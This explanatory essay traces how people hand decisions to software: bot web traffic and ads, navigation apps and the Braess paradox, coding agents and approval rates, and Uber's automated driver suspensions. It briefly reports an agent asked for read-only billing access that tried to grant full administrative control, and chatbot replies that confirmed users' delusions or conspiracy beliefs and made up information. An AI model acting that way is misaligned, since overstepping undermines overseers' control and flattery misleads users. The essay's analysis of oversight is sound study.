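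The two Cloudflare figures differ mainly because people and bots load pages differently. Suppose a person and a crawler, a program that collects web pages, open the same article. The person's browser requests the HTML file and 50 images, scripts and other files, while the crawler requests only the HTML. The crawler then accounts for half of the HTML requests but only one of the 52 total requests. The real gap is smaller because many bots request other files too. Neither figure measures attention, and VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that the HTML figure excludes streaming, gaming and apps, where people spend much of their time.

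Each company also sees a different part of the web, mostly its own customers' sites, and has its own way of spotting bots. Some bots identify themselves, but companies have to infer the rest from their behaviour, and an AI system that works through a normal browser can look just like its user.

Bots had probably overtaken people online before Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the June figure, although news reports said it was the first time. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's data show that people made 43.5% of HTML requests in 2025 and software made the rest. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, IBM engineer Rynne Whitnah says that bots have in a sense outnumbered people online for a long time, and calls the latest change "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

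The companies that publish these numbers also sell protection against bots. Shadow AI Watch, a site that uses Imperva's report, warns that the findings support the commercial position of Imperva's owner, Thales. Cloudflare offers tools to block crawlers or charge them. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can't easily check them because the companies hold the underlying records.

### What the bots are doing

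Search engine crawlers copy pages so that people can find them, which brings readers to the site, but crawlers that collect text for training AI models may send back almost nobody. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that in July 2025 the AI company Anthropic crawled 38,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, down from 286,000 in January. Perplexity, an AI search company, crawled 194 pages per visitor in July. Publishers had already begun losing search visits to AI summaries.

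Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as comparing hotel prices, were still a tiny part of AI traffic in 2025. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* describes data from the security company HUMAN Security, which attributed 68% of AI traffic that year to training crawlers and 32% to programs that collect information for immediate use. Agents that operate websites the way a person does made up about 1.7%. Automated traffic as a whole grew by more than 23%, and human traffic by about 3%.

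A rise in bot traffic can therefore reflect what people want. Sandi Besen, also of IBM, notes that a single question to a research agent may set off about 20 searches. If the user would otherwise have opened three pages herself, human traffic falls by three visits and bot traffic rises by 20 or more, even though she wanted the same information.

Bots can make over half of HTML requests while measured ad fraud stays below 1%, partly because most crawlers collect a page's text and don't need to load its ads. Advertising systems can also ignore crawlers that identify themselves.

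### Campaigns and purchases without people

Advertising platforms are now trying to automate the decisions made before the auction. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to let companies automate whole campaigns by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and Meta's software would produce the ad and choose who should see it. The industry body IAB (2026) surveyed more than 200 American advertising buyers and found that 69% were increasing their focus on generative AI in campaigns, down from 78% in January.

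Automating more of the work makes advertising results harder to interpret. Microsoft began introducing new automated bidding models shortly before the 2026 Black Friday sales. Digiday suggests that if a shop's sales rose that week, it would be hard to tell whether the new software or the season was responsible.

Software has also started to act for buyers. In September 2025, OpenAI let American ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, though they still had to confirm the order. That November, Amazon sued to stop Perplexity's agent from shopping on its site for users. A year later, Amazon was advertising its Black Friday deals in ChatGPT while restricting OpenAI's access to product information on its site.

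### Whether people still matter to it

Nearly all of this money still depends on people buying things. In the IAB survey, 63% of buyers named winning customers as a goal of their spending, more than any other goal. A company whose ads reach only bots will sell nothing through them, and someone will eventually ask why. With made-for-advertising sites, this took several years because the software's reports looked good.

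Advertising is a fair precursor of the amplification of poor targets that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bidding software found visible ads at low prices, as its users had asked, and some of those users lost sales as a result. Advertising is only an analogue of people becoming unnecessary, because an ad auction would soon run out of money without human customers to buy what is advertised.

Purchasing agents could change this more than bot traffic has, because they would make the choices through which consumers steer production. If a woman asks an agent for walking boots and accepts its first suggestion, she still pays and can return them, but the choice depended mostly on the agent's criteria. Sellers then have less reason to persuade her and more reason to influence the agent. In the IAB survey, 76% of ad buyers were already focusing more on how their content appears in AI-generated answers.

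Whitnah raises a related problem for news sites, which advertising helps to fund. If agents read the articles instead of people, advertisers have no audience to pay for. One answer is to charge for agents' access. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new sites (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). It has since added separate controls for search, training and agents, and a way to protect pages that carry ads (Cloudflare, 2026). It has also opened a waiting list for a service that would let a site charge for any page. A newspaper that relied on such charges would earn money when agents fetched its articles, whether or not anyone read them.

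## Navigation apps and control of local roads

Many drivers already accept a program's choice of route without checking it, as a shopper might accept an agent's first suggestion. In China alone, navigation apps had more than 300 million monthly users in early 2019, according to market research cited in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*. A driver's route also affects other drivers and the people who live along it, even if they have never opened the app.

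### How an app picks a route

Drivers' phones regularly send their positions to the company that runs the app. Its software calculates how fast cars are moving on each stretch of road and usually combines this with records of past traffic at that hour to estimate how long each stretch takes to drive. It then searches for the route with the shortest total time. If a jam forms ahead, the app can repeat the search and suggest a different route.

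A navigation app normally looks for the fastest trip for the driver who asked and ignores the delay she causes everyone else. Suppose a road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, so that 2,000 cars take 20 minutes each. One more car adds a hundredth of a minute to each of the other trips. That is too little for anyone to notice, but it adds up to 20 minutes, about as long as the new driver's own time on the road. Economists call this kind of effect on other people an externality. Drivers delayed each other this way long before they had phones, but they knew fewer routes and couldn't see the jams ahead.

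### 4,000 cars and a free shortcut

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that, when drivers choose this way, a new road can make everyone's trip longer. In the standard example, 4,000 cars travel between two towns by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. If 2,000 cars take each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

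Now suppose a link that takes no time to cross joins the midpoints of the two routes, so that a driver can use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try it needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow and the narrow roads fill up, until all 4,000 cars use the link and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

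An app can have the same effect as building the link if the link is a residential street that only locals used to know. The table shows what happens as more drivers learn about the street, assuming they come equally from both routes and the rest keep to their current routes.

| Drivers using the link | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
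| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Average travel time falls slightly when a few drivers know about the shortcut, and it is lowest when 500 do. But to keep the number at 500, an app would have to hide the shortcut from the other 3,500 drivers, each of whom could save over 20 minutes by taking it. Those drivers would have a good reason to switch to a rival app that showed it.

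### What the models predict

Alexandre Bayen's group at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated this process for the I-210 motorway at Pasadena in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (2017). As the share of drivers with apps rose, more cars left the motorway for the main city streets to the north and south. At about 17% app use, the motorway and the city routes took the same time, so no driver could save time by switching. The diversion can relieve the motorway, but city streets carry heavy traffic less efficiently because they have traffic lights and stop signs.

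*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) summarises a similar model by Cabannes, who has also published with Bayen. The model divides drivers into those with apps and those without. Wider app use can increase total travel time, as in the lower rows of the table, and send more through traffic onto secondary roads. In other models, carefully limiting what drivers know produces better overall results.

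Live data can also make traffic less steady, which is the subject of *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020). Its models allow for conditions to change while drivers are on their way. For example, an app might send 500 cars to an empty side road that fills up before the last of them arrive, then send the next 500 back to the motorway.

In simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that the more drivers used navigation services, the more the recommended routes converged on a small set of roads. This held for every city and service in the study. This finding and the Berkeley result, in which apps spread traffic out, can both be true if drivers leave the motorway by the same few shortcuts. That would also explain why residents complain bitterly in some villages but notice nothing in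 others.

All of these results come from simulations that depend on the researchers' assumptions about how drivers respond. Evidence of effects on real roads is much harder to find, partly because a traffic counter records a passing car but not whether its driver was following an app.

### Leonia's closed streets

Leonia, a New Jersey borough, lies a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Commuters had cut through it for decades before navigation apps, as WNYC reported in *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018), but officials said Google-owned Waze and similar apps had made the traffic much worse. In January 2018 the borough closed 60 streets to outsiders with no business there. According to Olohan, in *Leonia road closures called ‘legally invalid’*, the closures ran from 6 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 9 p.m. every day, including weekends. The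 penalty was $200 or up to 15 days in jail.

The police chief said Waze had been "extremely helpful and extremely cooperative" and had changed its app to show the closures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic congestion due to apps*. In April 2018, Brazeal's *Roads for Residents Only* relayed a report that the streets had become calmer. But the borough's lawyer later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. If both accounts are right, signs and an altered map were enough to divert drivers without any fines.

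Local shops complained of losing customers, and officials in neighbouring Englewood also objected. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia on her commute, sued the borough, and the state's transport department joined the case. In August 2018 Judge Bariso annulled the closures because they affected a state road and the department had not approved them. CBS News reported that he also told the borough to take down its signs and notify the app companies. In October he refused to suspend his order. Bariso (2018) wrote in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* that residents were not suffering from the traffic but simply had to leave a few minutes earlier for work or school.

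Leonia had meanwhile passed revised ordinances. The state's transport commissioner rejected them based on a 1955 legal opinion, without reviewing the borough's evidence. An appeal court sent the matter back to her in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020). She reviewed the evidence and rejected the ordinances again. The court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022), which left the closures without legal force.

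The commissioner's second decision relied partly on traffic counts. She wrote that they showed Leonia's rush-hour patterns did not come from drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge by local streets. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the side-street effect in Leonia, and it contradicts the usual account of what the apps did there. The department was a party to the dispute, and the ruling gives no figures. But Leonia's evidence was weak too, because it still relied on a 1998 report, written years before anyone had a navigation app.

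Waze cooperated with Leonia, but the state overruled the borough. The state had a reasonable concern, since a town that closes its streets pushes traffic into neighboring towns such as Englewood.

### Tyrol's detour bans

Holidaymakers driving between Germany and Italy often cross Tyrol, a mountainous Austrian province with few main roads. Since 2019 Tyrol has banned through traffic from certain side roads during the main holiday seasons, generally on weekends and public holidays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. The motorway exits stay open, according to Land Tirol's *Fahrverbote für den Großraum Innsbruck/Innsbruck Land*, but police and sworn road wardens enforce the bans.

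Drivers whose destination lies on the closed road may pass. Campers can prove this with a booking for a local site, as the motorhome magazine promobil explains in *Ohne Buchung kein Durchkommen für Camper* (2026). Fines start at €90, but officers often just make people turn round.

Officers turned back 413,600 vehicles in summer 2025 and 411,400 the following winter, and about four in five of the winter total were in two districts. Unlike the results from Berkeley and Italy, these are counts of real cars, but they depend partly on how much the police checked. Tyrol had increased its checks and spent about €550,000 on them that winter. The counts also don't show how many drivers were following an app. According to stol.it's *Tiroler Abfahrverbote*, the province's transport minister said that many through travellers end up on municipal roads out of ignorance, and sometimes on forest tracks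 or cross-country ski trails. Drivers who ended up on ski trails probably didn't know the area and may have been following an app.

When the bans began, Tyrol sent the details to Austria's interior ministry, which supplies traffic data to navigation companies, as stol.it reported at the time. But the companies did not have to use this information. In a debate in the Nationalrat (2026), the lower house of Austria's parliament, one member said drivers ignored bans that their satnavs did not show. On 25 March 2026 the house voted unanimously to make navigation companies display the bans and account for them when calculating routes. Companies that do not comply face penalties, according to Kronen Zeitung's *Navigationsgeräte müssen Abfahrverbote anzeigen* (2026).

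Police still had to enforce the law. In August 2026, a dispute arose because nobody was checking whether drivers obeyed an exit ban at Nassereith, near the Fernpass road. Daum (2026) reported in *Ab Samstag werden Pkw wieder zurückgeschickt* that the dispute was settled with an agreement to start sending cars back again.

In September the Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC concluded that the bans in Tyrol and neighbouring Salzburg had clearly eased traffic on side roads over the summer, according to Heute's *ÖAMTC überrascht mit Prognose alle Autofahrer* (2026). It gave no traffic counts for those roads. Official sources had also reported almost 10% fewer jams across Austria than in summer 2025. Drivers therefore had less reason to leave the main routes, which makes the new law's effect hard to isolate.

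One event that summer suggests that warning drivers before they set out could also reduce jams. A demonstration closed the Fernpass road on the morning of Saturday 1 August, in the middle of the holiday season, but hardly any jams followed. The press had covered the plan heavily, and the club observed people taking other routes and, above all, travelling at other times. Live rerouting can't do as much, because it starts when drivers are already on the road.

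Navigation apps are a mild precursor of the amplification that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because they make drivers better at pursuing an aim that already harmed villages but don't make drivers unnecessary. The Austrian law also addresses the competition problem in the Braess example. A company that hid a shortcut on its own could lose users to its competitors, but a rule that binds them all removes most of that risk.

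### Time, fuel and memory

Drivers benefit from navigation apps in ways that the complaints from Leonia and Tyrol mostly leave out. An app can guide a driver through an unfamiliar city and warn her about an accident in time to avoid it. In the Braess example, the first 500 users save 20 minutes each while the other 3,500 drivers lose two and a half minutes each, for a small net gain overall. The evidence that apps save fuel is weaker. In the Italian simulations, navigation services reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and so presumably fuel use, when traffic was light, but cars delay each other least in light traffic.

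Apps may also weaken people's ability to find their own way. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when navigating without it. When 13 of the drivers were retested three years later, those who had used GPS more since the first test showed a steeper decline in spatial memory.

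Thirteen people are far too few to settle the matter, and worsening memory may itself lead people to use the app more often. Four years later, *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reported that few studies had yet examined how using navigation aids relates to the ability to navigate without them.

If the effect is real, it makes the apps harder to give up, a worry people also have about language models and writing. But drivers who could no longer find their way without an app could still follow road signs, which mostly point to the main road.

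## Handing knowledge work and decisions to language models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, people mostly used language models by typing questions into a chat window, and they decided for themselves what to do with the answers. By 2026, many also let a model open files, run programs and send messages without asking first.

Language models can at least attempt legal research, bookkeeping, programming and office correspondence, unlike a program that prices rides. Their spread is therefore a more direct test of the gradual disempowerment argument, which depends on machines being able to replace people in nearly every role.

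### Advice, drafts and actions

Suppose a small firm's customers pay late. The office manager can ask a model for advice, such as whether the contract allows a late fee, and then decide what to do. She can have it draft a reminder that she reads and sends herself. Or she can let an agent act without approving each step, by giving it access to the accounts and the mailbox and telling it to chase every overdue invoice. The agent may send 40 letters before she looks at any of them.

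An agent takes the last step itself, while a model that only writes drafts leaves that step to the user, which is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A manager who sends every draft unread has delegated as much as one who uses an agent. She can also end up delegating her decisions if she stops questioning the model's advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how following advice can deepen reliance on it, but includes no data.

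### From asking to delegating

In ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025, asking was still more common than delegating. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* classifies 49% of messages as "asking" for information or advice, 40% as "doing" (requesting a piece of work), and 11% as expressing views or feelings. OpenAI still publishes figures in these categories, but excludes business accounts and Codex, its agent for programming and office work.

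In the chat window, use of Claude, Anthropic's model, shifted towards delegation and then partly back. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. But collaborative conversations, in which the user learns, revises or gets feedback, made up 52% by that November and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

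The larger change in delegation came when people moved to a different product. Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, its coding agent, and rated how much each conversation left to the model's judgment. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and a single human instruction in Claude Code. A gap remained when both products ran the same model, so product design seems to affect how much people delegate, though people may also choose Claude Code because they want to delegate.

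The growth of Codex is the best evidence of the shift to using models that take actions. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. They also compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in three groups, counting both users and output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes).

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
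|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations' accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

In August 2025 the share of organisations' users was barely above zero, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

The two columns differ so much because a few people use agents very heavily. Fewer than 1% of individual users produced 16.5% of that group's tokens through Codex, so on average each of them generated more than 16 times as many tokens through Codex as the average individual user generated in total. Tokens measure activity, not value, since an agent that rewrites a file five times produces five times the text.

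People are also handing over bigger jobs. A model estimated how long individual Codex users' tasks would take an experienced person. By its estimates, the share of users who submitted at least one task of over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in under six months. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. However, some Codex use is still only conversation, and about 40% of turns involved no outside tool.

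The Next Web points out that no independent party has verified OpenAI's figures. All of the researchers were affiliated with OpenAI, including two business-school academics who worked as paid contractors. OpenAI's own employees have no usage limits and work with people who know the tools, so their usage is a poor guide to that of ordinary offices. Growth multiples can also mislead because they don't show how many users there were at the start. OpenAI reports that weekly business users of Codex grew 108-fold in legal work from February 2026, compared with fivefold in engineering. A company that went from one lawyer to 108 and from 1,000 engineers to 5,000 would show the same growth.

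Giving people a model does not always change their work. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dillon and co-authors in which employees received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The employees saved time, mostly on email, but there was little sign that they took on more or different tasks.

### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

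At Uber and Amazon, the company sets the software's objective. In a coding session, the person giving the instructions mostly sets it, though 30% of the planning is already a lot to leave to the model.

People who know the subject still get more from language models. One instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as a passed test, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or better. Expertise in the problem mattered more than training as a programmer. When sessions produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of software engineers' rate. If that holds outside these sessions, firms will still need people who understand their business, while programmers will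 lose some of the leverage they had as the only people who could write the code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the coding agent Claude Code typically worked alone for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

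New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruption counts don't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

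Among actions by agents that other companies build on Claude, 73% appeared to have a person involved somewhere, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest work, but only 67% in the hardest. Claude itself rated each action separately, without seeing any later review. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where tests can often catch errors before they do harm, so the figures may not hold for medicine or finance.

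### Testing the person who approves

Claude Code used to ask permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because 97% of the commands may have been safe.

Partway through a coding session, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers a plainly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier, a second model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

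On 14 August 2026 that classifier replaced step-by-step approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can choose manual approval, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The company had an interest in this result, because it sells more work when agents stop less often. The testers were also not risking their own code, and might have been more careful at their own firms. The share of dangerous commands blocked is an incomplete measure too, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, the refusal rate late in a session was near 5%, which is so low that I doubt better motivation would have made the old arrangement work. People had already stopped exercising most of the control they gave up here, much as recruiters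 tend to follow a recommended shortlist.

Users pay more attention to plans than to individual commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of its requests to run a command. A plan is short, and users can compare it with what they wanted. This suggests asking for human approval at the few points where people have something to judge. But that approach leaves the many steps in between to a classifier built by Claude's developer, and agents sometimes exceed their instructions. In one case, Claude was asked to set up read-only billing access and tried to grant full administrative control.

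### How much code models write

Companies often measure delegation by the share of their code that AI produces. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

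These figures all come from the companies themselves, and they measure different things. Pichai's figure covers new code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed. Anthropic's 80% counts code that made it into the product. Its 26% measures how much of the research Claude directs under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Claude can write most of the code without directing most of the research. If it wrote 80% of the code in each of ten equal projects, but researchers chose the question and method in seven, it would lead at most three.

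The second Anthropic figure therefore says more about who is steering, but it is hard to check from outside.

A company can also write far more code without releasing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Related research that Johnston and colleagues cite suggests that the gap comes from later steps that people still carry out.

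### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Outside work, people also ask models about their partners, their health and their quarrels. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

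They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A model might wrongly convince her that the land is scrub. It might press her into ranking economic needs above the forest when she does not really believe they matter more. Or she might let it write her public comment, which might misstate her position.

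A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures whether a conversation could have one of these effects. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. In some of the conversations studied, Claude told users they were right to believe in a conspiracy against them.

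Personal topics carried more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. These percentages include moderate cases, such as repeatedly asking the model what to do, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.076%.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting people. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Several regretted sending a message that Claude had written, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never come back to say so.

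Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, and so did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted or made judgments against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Users who don't notice that they have been misled have no reason to give a low rating. Approval therefore has the same flaw as the clicks and viewing time that feeds rely on, and a company that trains its model on it may reward answers that people would reject on reflection. In a separate test, however, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged disempowering ones.

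In over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. The cause is unknown. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise took several months. It also appeared within high-risk topics, so a shift in topics can't explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have complained less about simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, so that personal conversations became a larger share of those rated.

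*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes these individual losses from structural disempowerment, and I think that is right. A woman who regrets a message she sent with Claude's help has lost something, but she can stop asking Claude, and her employer and government need her as much as before.

### Skills that people stop using

The same study does not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may be no worse off. The loss matters when people need the skill to see what is true, judge it or act on it, and checking a machine's work is such a skill.

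The best-known case of possible skill loss involves doctors. Budzyń et al. (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so they had learned the skill before the software arrived. But the study did not assign patients at random, and those examined without the software may have differed between the two periods. The software was also an image-recognition system, not a language model.

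Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers, mostly junior, worked on tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and on a quiz soon afterwards they scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter, although the researchers did not randomise this. Those who asked it to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

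Most users don't report such a loss. Of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's survey, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill. I put more weight on the quiz, though it was small, because people are poor judges of what they have failed to learn.

If the effect lasts, it would make reliance on these models harder to reverse. A firm can cancel its subscription in a day, but training people to do the work without the models may take years. The junior programmers who would learn least are also the ones who would later have to review the agents' work.

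### A virtual minister and a consultation tool

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become the minister for public procurement and keep corruption out of government contracts. The president's decree, however, made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with a politician whom voters can remove. Diella's practical influence depends on how often officials award a contract against its recommendation.

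The British government built a tool called Consult, which uses a language model to sort the public's replies to official consultations into themes. In an early trial, it processed replies from more than 2,000 people to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the results, which closely matched their own. The government said officials spent about 75,000 days a year on such analysis.

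Consult does not make decisions, and ministers can still ignore its findings, as they could when officials read the responses. But consultations are one way people influence a government between elections. If officials later stop checking its output, an objection that fits none of the themes may never reach a human reader.

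## What workers, regulators and users have changed by objecting

People have objected to most of the systems described so far, with widely varying results. An Uber driver locked out by software might win a copy of his records, a human review, a rule that software may not lock drivers out, a system with a different objective, or the removal of the system. Records and reviews can leave the software unchanged, so a victory in court may not change anyone's working conditions.

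### Disclosure

In July 2020 Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union launched a legal complaint against Uber in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters. Fortune (2020) reported the union's claim that Uber kept secret profiles of drivers, with categories such as "negative attitude" and "late arrival". The union wanted Uber to show drivers this information and explain how its software used it.

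On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three such cases. Two were against Uber, one of them brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the third was against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, over data that included a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" of each driver. The court classed several of the companies' decisions as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and closing accounts on suspicion of fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

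Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand these decisions. According to ADCU, Uber had to disclose which factors led to a dismissal and how they were weighted, so that drivers could challenge the dismissal.

Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to two dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. At that rate, a year's delay would cost less than €1.5 million, which a company of Uber's size can easily afford.

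In the 2023 litigation, drivers asked for information and the court ordered Uber to provide it. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* overstates this result when it says the litigation overturned "robo-firing". Data requests also supplied the records for the Oxford audit of drivers' pay, and campaigners now cite that audit in a much larger case against Uber.

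### Review by a person

A complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers led to a fine of €825 million. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed it in 2020 with CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over the investigation and fined Uber in August 2026. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in decisions to deactivate drivers.

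Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes two kinds of automated decisions Uber made about drivers from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, for example for seeming to take detours to raise the fare. The regulator said software also permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings.

Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says suspensions were usually brief. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is small, but it covers a single year and excludes suspensions, and drivers lose income even when a suspension lasts only a week.

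Uber says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. The regulator's findings stop in 2022, so they don't show how well those reviews work today. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed and that three earlier Dutch fines also remain unresolved. Six years after the complaint, the drivers have a finding in their favour but no compensation from this case. A Swiss group that helped them is preparing a separate claim for damages.

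### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would make human review a routine duty. It covers work that people get through apps and websites, from food delivery to cleaning and translation. Its two main parts deal with whether these people are employees and how software may manage them.

Suppose an app sets the price of each delivery, tracks a courier's route and offers her less work if she refuses too often. If national law treats these facts as signs of "direction and control", a court must presume that she is an employee, even if her contract classifies her as self-employed. Unless the platform proves otherwise, she gains an employee's rights, such as paid holiday and sick pay. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that for existing contracts the presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026.

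Most of the rules on software also protect self-employed workers. A platform must tell them which factors its systems use and how these affect the outcome. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks. If it has breached the worker's rights, it must correct the decision within another two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation.

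People describe this as the directive's ban on dismissal by algorithm, but software can still pick out the accounts to close, and a busy employee might approve every one. To guard against that, the directive requires enough competent staff with authority to overrule the software, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Such a rule could have helped the case managers at naviHealth, whose bosses held them to within 1% of a program's prediction.

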